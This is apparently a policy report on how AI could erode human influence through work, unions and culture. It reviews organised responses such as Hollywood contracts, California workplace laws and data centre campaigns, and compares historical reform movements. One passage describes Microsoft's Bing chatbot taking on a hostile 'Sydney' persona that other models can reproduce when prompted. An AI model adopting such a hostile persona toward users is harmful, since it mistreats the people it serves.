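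It is uncertain how often AI will cause this kind of loss. Becher and Stegmueller compared districts with strong and weak unions, but they did not observe what happens when a union shrinks, because membership within each district hardly changed during the years they studied. Few private-sector workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are unionised, though public administration, which is also office work, is much more unionised. What unions do with their money and volunteers depends more on how many members they have than on whether a strike would hurt the employer. If AI took away much of a union's bargaining power but its members kept their jobs, the union could still make the local representative pay attention to poor constituents, at least until its membership fell.

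### Who makes what people hear and read

Cultural influence is people's capacity to shape the beliefs, habits, art and media they live with. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this has limited how harmful a culture could become, because a practice that badly damaged a community tended to disappear with the community. AI could remove this limit by making cultural works, choosing which ones spread and eventually becoming a large part of their audience.

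In early 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine developed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so text about Sydney became training material for later models. Models from other companies can now take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it seems to have persisted largely because machines reproduce it easily.

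People could lose influence over culture while making more of it than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human musicians and writers might likewise flourish in small niches, or spend their time working out what a recommendation system will promote. Listeners and readers would lose little on any given day, and many would enjoy what they heard and read.

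Music offers the clearest measurements, because a streaming service receives every track and counts every play. Deezer, a French service, uses software that looks for traces music generators leave in the audio. Its reported count of fully AI-generated uploads rose from 10,000 a day in January 2025 to 50,000 in November and 75,000 in April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. By June these uploads averaged about 90,000 a day and made up more than half of new uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

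Hardly anyone listens to fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer. They account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload tracks and fake the plays to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine plays of AI music could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. Kulveit and colleagues count only widely consumed content, and by that measure people still make nearly all the music on Deezer.

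However, Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why so few people hear them. A service that recommended AI music freely could have very different figures. Deezer's software looks for fully generated tracks, so a song a person wrote with a lot of help from AI may count as human. Deezer also sells the software to other companies, which gives it an interest in making the problem look large and the software look accurate.

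Listeners may not be much of a safeguard. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries commissioned by Deezer, 97 per cent could not tell AI music from human music when given two AI songs and one real one. A random guess at which song was real would be right a third of the time, so the test's design probably explains part of that result. In the same survey, 80 per cent wanted clear labels on fully generated music, which suggests that people care who made a song even when they can't hear the difference, but they can't act on that preference without labels.

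Musicians could also lose money. Streaming services typically pay royalties from a shared pool, so each fake play takes a little from everyone else with music on the service. Deezer removes the fake plays it detects from the pool and calls the remaining effect on artists minimal. A study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, forecast that nearly a quarter of creators' revenue, as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. CISAC represents creators, and Deezer took part in the study.

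The shares for music may not apply to articles and pictures, which are spread across millions of websites that count their own visitors. No single company can see both what people publish and what they look at, as a music service can.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička expects organised resistance to change the course of events. He points out that the feedback loops in Kulveit and colleagues' account all make matters worse, and argues that there should also be loops in which the loss of influence provokes opposition and the opposition slows the loss. Opposition can begin before the loss happens, because people act on what they believe. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take control of society might strike, vote or legislate against it early enough to prevent that. Jedlička calls such a break in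 social life, brought on by the expectation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

He also thinks a variety of national outcomes is more likely than a "global and permanent" loss of influence. He argues that the European Union's tradition of labour protection and the Chinese Communist Party's control over China's economy would each shape how AI spreads.

These are good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth and uniform, and they weaken the case for calling it irreversible. But companies and governments still have incentives to replace people. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a suppressed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He uses history to suggest possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are.

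His historical cases also involve concentrated losses. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s were defending their livelihoods, and Jedlička notes that the direct impact of their revolts was often short-lived. Riots over a slight decline in a legislature's responsiveness are harder to find. Resistance would also have to use the leverage that people were losing, so much would depend on whether it came early enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated policing to keep protest in check, but Jedlička thinks they have not justified this assumption.

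### Ten losses on the five measures

Jedlička also suggests that when a company cuts jobs, whether AI really was the cause matters less than whom the public holds responsible. This helps explain how a diffuse loss can become easier to trace when a campaign or a label identifies a culprit, even if nothing else about the loss has changed.

A diffuse loss can also become larger for particular people. Weaker civic leverage would affect most citizens very little until a government used its new freedom, perhaps by cutting a pension or banning a protest. The people affected would then suffer a large, sudden loss that they could clearly trace to the government, but they would have less power to reverse it than they had ten years earlier. A concentrated loss can also become diffuse. As illustrators leave the trade, their association has fewer members to speak for, and the loss becomes a general change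 in who makes pictures.

The table rates ten losses by the measures of concentration. "Measured" means that someone has counted the loss or surveyed the people who bear it, "inferred" means that evidence from a related case supports it, and "speculative" means that it rests mainly on an argument about incentives.

| Loss | Size per person | Number of people | Ease of tracing | Existing organisation | Timing | Evidence | How it could move |
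|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators' lost commissions | Large | Thousands | Easy | Professional association | With each lost job | Measured | More diffuse as illustrators leave the trade |
| Starting jobs that employers never offer | Large | Tens of thousands or more | Very hard | None | Over years | Measured, cause disputed | More concentrated if large employers announce an end to trainee hiring |
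| Noise and lost land beside a data centre | Moderate to large | One locality | Easy | Residents' groups | When the developer seeks a permit | Inferred | Little change |
| Higher electricity bills from data centres | Small | All of a utility's customers | Hard | Weak | Over years | Inferred | More concentrated if bills show the cost separately |
| Union members' loss of their union | Large | The members | Easy | The union, until it closes | When a workplace closes | Inferred | More diffuse if employers just leave vacancies unfilled |
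| Weaker representation for poorer residents where unions shrink | Small | About a third of a district | Very hard | Only the union | Over several elections | Inferred | More concentrated if legislators then cut a particular benefit |
| Royalties that musicians lose to AI tracks | Small so far | Everyone with music on the service | Moderate | Authors' societies | With each payment | Measured on Deezer, minimal | More concentrated if AI tracks win real listeners in one genre |
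| People's share of the culture that everyone consumes | Small | Everyone | Hard without labels | Creators' groups only | Over years | Measured for music on Deezer, speculative elsewhere | Easier to trace if services label AI work |
| Citizens' leverage as workers and taxpayers | Small at first, possibly very large | Everyone | Very hard | No dedicated body | Over decades | Speculative | Suddenly concentrated if a government withdraws services or rights |
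| Protection from soldiers and officials who can refuse orders | Small until a crisis | Everyone | Moderate, since each purchase is a decision | Weak | In steps, as governments buy systems | Speculative | Suddenly concentrated if a government targets one group |

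## Who has organised against AI losses, and whom do their gains cover?

Unions, the entertainment industry and people living near proposed data centres have led much of the organising against AI so far. Some of their gains cover only workers under a union contract, while others cover every employee or every resident of a state.

### Hollywood's writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. According to Fortune (2023), studios had said it was too early to bargain over AI and wanted to wait until 2026. The writers won a contract after nearly five months. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* reports that studios must tell writers if material they are given came from AI, and cannot force writers to use AI tools. The contract did not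 stop studios from training AI on scripts they own.

SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, also went on strike in 2023. It won rules requiring that performers consent to and are paid for digital replicas, which are computer-generated likenesses of a real person's voice or appearance. Under its 2025 contract for advertisements, using a replica to generate a performance costs one and a half times the usual session fee. SAG-AFTRA says other terms remove the economic advantages of using wholly artificial performers, which would give advertisers less reason to replace actors.

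Both unions agreed new contracts with the studios in 2026, for four years instead of the usual three. The writers kept their 2023 protections and gained little on AI. According to Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026), a company must now notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the deal, including payment for writers, but the contract sets no price. People familiar with the talks told TheWrap (*Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*) that the studios did not want to set one because none was about to make such a deal.

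The writers had a more urgent problem with their guild's health plan. Studios were making fewer films and programmes, so contributions to the plan had fallen, and it had lost $122 million in two years. The new contract rescued the plan with $321 million, which the guild's leaders called their most significant accomplishment. The contract also raises the earnings a writer needs to qualify for the plan from $46,759 to $53,773, so a writer who loses some of her work to AI could lose her health insurance too. The contract runs until 1 May 2030, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026), so the writers have a long wait before they can bargain over the whole agreement again.

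The actors' 2026 contract addresses "synthetic performers", which AI generates without copying any particular person. In an attached memorandum, producers state that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. The statement will be difficult to enforce because it records an intention and includes a loosely worded exception. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 90 per cent of votes were in favour of the contract, but only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted.

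The writers' and actors' contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A novelist or illustrator whose work trains a studio's AI system gets nothing from the writers' terms. Audiences may see more human performances because of the actors' contract, but they have no say if the union trades the clause away in 2030.

### California's workplace laws

Unions have also asked state legislatures for rules that cover people outside their membership. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt 2025) describes a guide to more than 350 bills and laws that unions introduced or that directly affect workers. Many concern a single occupation, such as nursing or teaching. But in 2025 unions in California, Massachusetts and several other states also proposed rules on surveillance and automated management for all workers, including independent contractors,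 in firms of every size. None of these proposals became law that year.

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed three narrower bills, all sponsored by the state's federation of labour unions. The federation represents 2.3 million union members (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026), but the laws also cover employees who have never paid union dues.

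SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is the best known of the three and takes effect on 1 July 2027. If a warehouse's software scores a packer as too slow and recommends dismissing her, her employer cannot rely on the score alone. If the score is the main reason for dismissing her, a person must corroborate it, for example with a supervisor's evaluation, her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot confirm the score, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it. If the employer dismisses her, it must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person checked the result. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

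The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, lets the reviewer corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner missed half of the packer's parcels, the records would still match the score. The Act also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer has a reason to describe the software as one factor among several. That is harder to do because, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

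Amendments in the legislature removed the bill's protection for drivers and couriers who work through apps. Earlier versions covered "workers" and applied to "deactivation", which is what platforms call closing a worker's account. The amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and struck out most references to deactivation, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the final law excludes them without needing an explicit exemption. According to Khan and Bernhardt, Uber drivers were among the workers who had documented automated firing for years, so the law doesn't cover some of the people who helped make the case for it.

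Enforcement is also weak. The Labor Commissioner, the state official who polices employment law, "may" enforce the Act, whereas an earlier version would have required the Commissioner to do so. Public prosecutors can sue too. According to a second article in The National Law Review (2026), an employee cannot sue for lost wages or emotional distress, although she can claim civil penalties on the state's behalf. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour of a manager's time and costs $60, an employer saves money by skipping it whenever the chance of paying the penalty is below 12 per cent. This estimate leaves out legal fees and the punitive damages a court could add, but an employer that expects few inspections might take the risk. A similar bill in Congress would let workers sue for up to $20,000 per violation, or $40,000 if it was wilful or repeated, but the bill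 has little support.

A union contract can also waive the Act if it does so explicitly, sets out pay and conditions, and provides its own protection from automated management. Choi (2025), a state senator who opposed the 2025 bill, SB 7, argued in *Veto Request* that a similar clause freed unions from rules that every private business had to follow. Unions can use the waiver in bargaining, since an employer might offer higher pay for a contract with looser rules. Non-union employees gain nothing from the waiver, but the Act still protects them.

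Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported, and to restrictions he considered too broad. The sponsors of the 2026 bill removed much of what he had criticised. The other two bills also shrank before they reached him.

| Subject | What an earlier bill or version included | What Newsom signed |
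|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions (SB 7, then SB 947) | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion; independent contractors; notice before use in most cases | Discipline and dismissal of employees; notice afterwards |
| Layoffs caused by AI (SB 951) | First chance to bid for other jobs with the employer; lawsuits; notice when an employer stops hiring for a job because of AI | More detail in existing layoff notices; a state report on hiring |
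| Surveillance (AB 1883) | Limits on inferences from a person's gait or about legally protected activity; lawsuits by workers | Bans on inferring emotions and collecting neural data |

SB 951 makes some losses easier to trace. California already required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, defined as 50 or more people losing their jobs within 30 days at a site with at least 75 workers. From January 2027, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must be headed "This notice is for a technology displacement" and list the affected occupations, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system. The state will publish summaries of the notices and quarterly totals.

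These records will be useful to people who are not losing their jobs, including economists who disagree about how much damage AI is doing. But employers will initially decide what caused a layoff, and one that wants to avoid bad publicity could blame a reorganisation. The law also excludes layoffs at small offices and layoffs of film and broadcasting crews hired for a particular project, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

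From the same date, AB 1883 will bar employers from using AI surveillance to infer an employee's emotional state or to collect "neural data" (measurements of nervous system activity). It exempts tools that ensure safety, but the scope of this exemption is an open question, according to The National Law Review (2026). In a Senate committee, AB 1883's author removed workers' right to sue from the bill, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill through a coalition.

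The federation therefore won rules for millions of people who had done nothing to help it, as Olson's theory would predict. But all three bills lost the provision letting workers sue for damages, so employees without a union mostly depend on public officials choosing to enforce the rules. A union can usually enforce its own contract through a grievance procedure.

### Rights in a voice and a face

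Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in 2024 with the music industry's backing. It gives all individuals, not just recording artists, a right to their voice and visual likeness. A separate section protects the rights of music labels that have contracts with recording artists. In 2025, Denmark's government similarly proposed a change to copyright law that would protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, with a separate protection for artists' performances.

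A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would extend such a right across the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), but it still had to pass the full Senate and the House of Representatives. The bill would give individuals an intellectual property right in their voice and likeness, ban the distribution of unauthorised deepfakes and require online platforms to remove them. A platform that made no good-faith effort to remove them could owe up to $750,000 for each unauthorised work. SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter supporting the bill.

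This is the clearest case so far of an organised trade seeking a right for everybody. Performers had a commercial reason to want it, because they sell the use of their voices and faces. They could have asked for a law that protected only professionals, but a universal right is easier to defend in public. The bill's sponsor, Senator Chris Coons, said that "every American" should be able to decide how others use their voice and likeness.

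An equal right would still help some people more than others. A famous singer has a label to look for fakes and lawyers to pursue them, while most people would have to find a fake themselves. An amendment also limits liability when a deepfake happens to resemble someone who isn't famous. That seems reasonable, because any invented face will look like somebody, but it gives people accused of copying an ordinary person a defence that would not work against a film star.

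The bill could also cause a diffuse loss. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that the penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful material, and several senators from both parties raised concerns about free speech. A platform that faces a $750,000 penalty for leaving a fake online, but would lose much less by deleting a legitimate video, would probably delete too much. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries and lets people challenge a removal. But an ordinary user may not bother, for the same reason that people rarely fight any small loss. TikTok and YouTube support the bill even though they would have to carry out the removals.

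Likeness laws also do little about the loss of work. They let a voice actor object to a copy of her voice, but not to a synthetic voice that resembles nobody in particular and takes her bookings. The actors' contract addresses synthetic performers, though weakly, and it covers only productions by companies that signed it. The law would therefore protect everyone's identity but leave most people's work, and the influence that comes with it, as exposed as before.

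Whether NO FAKES passes may depend on a larger dispute over state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn wants to include it in a package that would replace some state AI laws, a year after the Senate fought over a proposal to block such laws.

### Campaigns against data centres

Residents have won the most visible local victories, blocking or delaying dozens of projects. But a delayed project may still be approved, and a developer who loses in one county can apply in the next. If that application succeeds, the noise and loss of land move to another town.

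Keeping a data centre out of a neighbourhood does less to protect residents from higher electricity bills. If the data centre moves 30 miles but stays with the same utility, the people who kept it out may still pay for its power lines. To prevent that, they would need a rule about prices, like the one Oregon passed in 2025. Its POWER Act puts data centres and other very large users in a separate class of customer, so that households do not pay for the equipment these users need. The Citizens' Utility Board, which represents the state's household customers, championed the law. The Board was already a permanent organisation and could work on a problem most customers had barely noticed, whereas neighbourhood campaigns usually have no such organisation.

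Residents' leverage over a data centre doesn't extend to the services it provides. Even a rule like Oregon's covers the cost of the buildings but not what companies do with the computers inside them. An insurer in a town with a data centre can automate its claims department using one in another state.

### Do people who expect to lose want different policies?

Groups that have not organised might still protect themselves by voting together. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of people in Great Britain about the risks and opportunities they expected from AI at work. About 24 per cent of workers expected to lose and 10 per cent to gain. These expectations partly matched experts' ratings of occupations, but also varied with education, age, gender and sector.

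The expected winners and losers supported redistribution to a similar degree but differed on immigration and on investment in education and training. People who fear for their jobs therefore don't seem to form a bloc that wants more redistribution than everyone else, though a single survey can't establish whether the fear caused any of these views. People may become more interested in redistribution once they have lost income.

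Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether politicians could rouse people about AI. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned some to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician, and the rest to read none. They then asked respondents whether politicians should intervene and offered them a choice of three petitions on Change.org.

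Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted intervention and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly change willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences.

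About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition and chose one to support, but only around 3 per cent signed. Part of the drop may be because the link appeared only at the end of the survey. Still, signing an online petition takes almost no effort, and campaigns that need time or money would probably lose more of their sympathisers.

The experiment varied political messages, not whether AI threatened anyone's job. The discussion paper reporting it has not been peer reviewed, and its data predate the 2026 polls showing widespread opposition to data centres. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, by Anelli and colleagues, that addresses exposure more directly. Anelli's team showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions on technology, such as a tax on automation or regulation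 of AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution. If that result holds, workers who see the threat to their own job may turn their attention to rules on AI, which could also cover other people.

*What is Work For?* (2026) compares workers by what they value in a job. Those who care most about status worried a good deal that AI would replace them but worried less about its effects on society. Campaigns led by such workers might seek protection only for their own profession. White-collar workers were also more likely to think AI would replace them within ten years (40 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers).

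### Exposed groups without a campaign

The bills that Khan and Bernhardt describe would stop AI from replacing teachers, nurses, court reporters, translators, drivers and several other occupations. Their examples do not include secretaries, bookkeepers, junior analysts or programmers, although AI does much of this office work well. Some of these workers have professional bodies, which mostly run examinations and training, and few have a union that could sponsor a bill. Software staff at the largest companies may turn to the courts instead. Current and former Meta employees have sued the company, claiming that it used AI systems to rank staff and choose whom to lay off, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). Such a lawsuit can compensate the people who bring it, but they can sue only after they have lost something.

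Graduates looking for their first job have even less protection. SB 7 would have regulated the software employers use to screen applicants, but SB 947 doesn't. Neither bill would have helped graduates when a job was never advertised. An earlier version of SB 951 came closest to helping them, because it would have required employers to give notice when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The signed law instead requires a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The report may recommend such notices, but a summary of existing research would also meet the law's requirements.

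## When have narrow groups won protections for everyone?

California's unions won workplace rules for people who had never joined a union. Older and much larger cases include campaigns by British mill workers, New York garment workers, American miners and people with AIDS, which were all followed by rules that covered others too. But two American programmes, pensions for Civil War veterans and the national minimum wage, left out many people who needed help at least as much as those they covered.

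### Ten hours in the mills

Textile workers in the north of England campaigned through the 1830s and 1840s for a ten-hour day. Committees of working men and the organiser Richard Oastler led the campaign in the factory districts, while Lord Ashley and John Fielden led it in Parliament, according to Harrison's *Ten Hours Act*. The campaigners wanted a limit for every mill worker because adults' work depended on children's, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts* explains.

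Gash (1973), in *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters*, describes local Conservatives and Anglicans who backed the workers' campaign from the start. Some manufacturers also joined, according to the UK Parliament. An owner who shortened his mill's hours risked losing orders to mills that ran longer, so he had a reason to prefer a law that also bound his competitors. A ten-hours bill failed by only ten votes in 1846, according to a factory inspector's history excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*, and Fielden's bill passed easily the next year.

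The 1847 Act limited women, and young people aged 13 to 18, to ten hours on weekdays and eight on Saturdays. Parliament set no limit for men. They could have gained anyway, because a mill could not run normally once the women and young people had gone home, but owners kept the men at their machines by working children in relays. Harrison dates the reduction in men's hours to 1853, when Parliament suppressed the relays. The Act therefore protected men too, but only six years later and only in textile mills, not on farms or in shops.

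### The Triangle fire

On 25 March 1911, fire broke out in a New York building where the Triangle Waist Company made women's blouses. Workers on the ninth floor found exits illegally locked or blocked by machinery, and the firemen's ladders reached only to the seventh floor. The fire killed 146 people, most of them women. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*, reformers, teachers, and civic and religious leaders then held a public meeting and set up a Committee on Safety, which lobbied the state for an investigation. Legislators were unusually receptive because the state capitol had caught fire a few days after the disaster.

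The legislature created the Factory Investigating Commission that June, with a mandate that went far beyond fire. Two powerful legislators, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, led it, and its members included Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor. At the first hearing its chief counsel, Abram Elkus, said that the fire had also drawn attention to "the less obvious but greater menace of unsanitary conditions". Investigators examined 3,385 workplaces. Of the 359 chemical plants they visited, only 41 had fans to remove poisonous gas and dust. Many of the workers there were immigrants who did not know what they were handling, and the resulting illnesses often took years to appear. The state investigated these slow, hard-to-trace losses because other workers had suffered a sudden one that everybody could see.

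Between 1912 and 1914 the legislature passed 13 of the commission's 17 bills. The new laws covered fire safety, ventilation, sanitation and machinery, and included special measures for foundries, bakeries and stores. The U.S. Department of Labor counts 20 safety and health laws, while Labor Arts' *The Triangle Fire* counts 36, probably because it includes laws on the employment of women and children. One of these barred employers from putting a woman back to work within four weeks of childbirth, according to Mission US (2020).

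The garment workers' union used the same public anger to recruit members, and by the mid-1920s it had bargained for better wages and benefits. Those gains came through contracts with garment employers, so a baker in Buffalo did not share in them, but the new laws entitled him to ventilation and fire exits.

The laws also needed defending. Employers said the new code would drive factories out of the state, and their supporters introduced bills to exempt plants by narrowing the legal definition of "factory". In 1915 a coalition held a public meeting to oppose these bills. Many passed anyway, but the governor vetoed all except one.

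### Miners and a law for nearly every workplace

On 20 November 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. Many more miners were slowly suffocating from black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. The following spring 40,000 miners in West Virginia went on strike for effective health and safety laws, defying their union's leaders, according to e-WV's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation*.

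Ken Hechler, a West Virginia congressman who fought for the law, writes in *The Development of the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* (Hechler, 1975) that the leaders of the United Mine Workers told him to work for a modest safety bill and forget about miners' health. They changed course only after the strike and after a rival challenged the union's president for his job. People outside the leadership did much of the work. Three doctors held rallies across the coalfields, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's office helped draft the bill, and Hechler chartered two small planes to bring seven Farmington widows to Washington while President Nixon was deciding whether to sign it.

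The Coal Act of 1969 limited dust in the air, required four federal inspections of every underground mine each year, and let inspectors close a mine when they found a life-threatening hazard, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*. It also provided benefits for victims of black lung. The act applied only to coal mining, but in December 1970 Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which was designed to protect more than 55 million workers in 4.1 million workplaces.

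President Johnson proposed a general safety law in January 1968, ten months before Farmington, so the idea of protecting everyone did not start with the coal miners. They may have helped to keep it alive after his bill failed.

Uranium miners are a better example. *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (MacLaury, 1998) describes how two government departments had rival plans for a safety programme in 1966. The health department wanted rules only for federal contractors, while the Labor Department wanted to regulate every workplace, and neither would give way. In March 1967 the Washington Post reported that uranium miners were dying of lung cancer caused by radiation underground. The story caught the attention of the Labor Secretary, Willard Wirtz, who found that his department already had the power to act and announced his own strict radiation limit in May. In *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, MacLaury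 writes that this had a "decisive impact" on the national programme. The White House budget office later chose the Labor Department's broader plan. MacLaury was the Labor Department's own historian, so he may have been inclined to credit its Secretary.

Donnelly (1982), in *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, instead attributes the law to unrest among ordinary union members. In 1965, for example, 12,000 Teamsters in Philadelphia walked out after a company fired four men who had refused to do work they considered dangerous. Johnson badly needed such workers' votes in 1968, and Nixon wanted them afterwards. Donnelly doubts that public alarm mattered, since the New York Times ran only seven articles on workplace safety in 1967, when officials drafted the bill, and 111 in 1969, when Congress was already debating it. But he also reports that safety caused no more than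 1.6 per cent of strikes in any year of the 1960s. He cites this to show that union leaders neglected the subject, but it also suggests that safety was a minor grievance for most strikers. On either account, the general law came from pressure by several groups rather than by a single trade.

The general law was also weaker than the miners' law in one important respect. A version of the bill would have let the Labor Secretary close a plant where workers were in imminent danger, but Congress removed that power in the final negotiations. The Act also left state and local government employees with only the protection their states provided.

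### Faster approval of drugs

On 11 October 1988 about 1,500 activists protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines Americans can buy, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. They belonged to the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) and allied groups, whose members were dying while experimental drugs waited for approval. They wanted a shorter approval process and an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) reports that they said they were not asking for unsafe or ineffective drugs, only for the FDA "to do it quicker".

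Conservatives who wanted less regulation also asked the FDA to move faster, though the activists had not recruited them and patients wanted speed for a different reason, to stay alive. The faster procedures that the FDA announced in 1988 grew from a request by a task force on regulation chaired by Vice President George Bush, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*. The activists were suspicious of the new procedures and pointed out that the agency had too little money and too few staff to carry them out.

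Two further changes followed, and both apply beyond AIDS. The "parallel track" lets patients take experimental drugs while trials are under way. Accelerated approval, which the FDA adopted in 1992, gives a drug an interim licence on condition that the company completes further studies. Highleyman (2021), in *AIDS Activists Pave the Way*, notes that the parallel track is open to patients with life-threatening conditions, so someone with cancer can benefit from a rule that AIDS patients fought for.

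POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, said in an article on the protest's anniversary that the changes had affected "every disease category". But the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the activists had only sped up an existing trend. Under Frank Young, who became the FDA's commissioner in 1984, the average time to approve a new drug had already fallen from 7.8 years to 4.2. The protest probably did more to shape the new rules than to start the move towards faster approval.

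The faster rules also carried a risk for everyone they covered, because the people who won them could be wrong. The FDA approved ddC, an AIDS drug made by Roche, under the accelerated procedure, and the company never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised, according to the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of ACT UP. A 1993 trial then dashed hopes that adding ddC to the standard drug, AZT, would help patients who had already taken AZT. "We were naive," Spencer Cox of the same group told Time. "There are standards for a reason."

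### Two protections that stopped short

During the American Civil War, the federal government began paying pensions to soldiers disabled while fighting for the Union (the North). Congress gradually loosened the conditions until the scheme became an old-age pension for almost every Union veteran. At its peak in 1893, it took up 41.6 per cent of the federal budget, according to Wilson (2010). From 1907 old age counted as a disability, and by 1910 more than 90 per cent of surviving veterans received government help, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *History of the Union federal and Confederate state pensions systems*.

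The veterans' pension scheme grew greatly but did not cover people outside the army and their families. A 70-year-old who had spent the war working in a foundry got nothing, even if he was as poor as a veteran of the same age. In her 1992 book *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers*, the sociologist Theda Skocpol attributes the veterans' success to politics, since they were easy to identify, well organised and numerous enough for politicians to compete for their votes. They also did not need to seek pensions for anyone else.

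The veterans' success may have delayed a general pension in the United States. Other industrial countries were setting up national old-age pensions at the time, but the veterans' scheme relieved the pressure for one, according to the History News Network. The scheme also gained a reputation for political favouritism and fraud, which the Social Security Administration's *Civil War Pensions* calls hard to confirm. Skocpol argues that this reputation made reformers wary of proposing similar spending for working men. Congress did not create Social Security, the national pension, until 1935.

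The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 is a partial failure. It set a national minimum wage and banned exploitative child labour, but its wage and hours rules exempted farm workers. They also left out most domestic workers, because the Act applied only to work connected with trade between states. These jobs were among the worst paid in the country, and Black workers held many of them in the South. Many historians attribute the exclusions to southern Democrats, whose votes President Roosevelt needed and who represented employers of cheap Black labour. Others give more weight to the difficulty of inspecting farms and private homes. Congress extended the minimum wage to some farm workers in 1966 and to most domestic workers in 1974, 36 years after the Act passed.

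### Four possible conditions

The successful cases suggest four conditions that could help a protection spread. The winners cannot easily keep it to themselves, they need allies, the gain takes the form of a statute, and some event makes outsiders feel at risk. The table applies these conditions to each case. It lists the mining law and the workplace law separately because they covered very different groups.

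| Case | Hard to keep to the winners? | Allies needed? | Form | Alarming event | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours, 1847 | Yes, since men and children worked together | Yes | Statute | None in particular | Textile workers, men included |
| New York factory laws, 1912–14 | Yes for exits and ventilation | Yes | Statutes | Triangle fire | Workers in many industries across the state |
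| Coal Act, 1969 | Only within a mine | Yes | Statute | Farmington | Coal miners and their families |
| Occupational safety law, 1970 | No | Yes | Statute | Disputed | Most employees |
| Faster drug approval, 1988–92 | No | Yes | Agency rules | The AIDS epidemic | Patients with life-threatening illnesses |
| Civil War pensions | No | Hardly | Statutes | The war | Union veterans and their families |
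| Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | No | Yes | Statute | The Depression | Many employees, but few on farms or in private homes |

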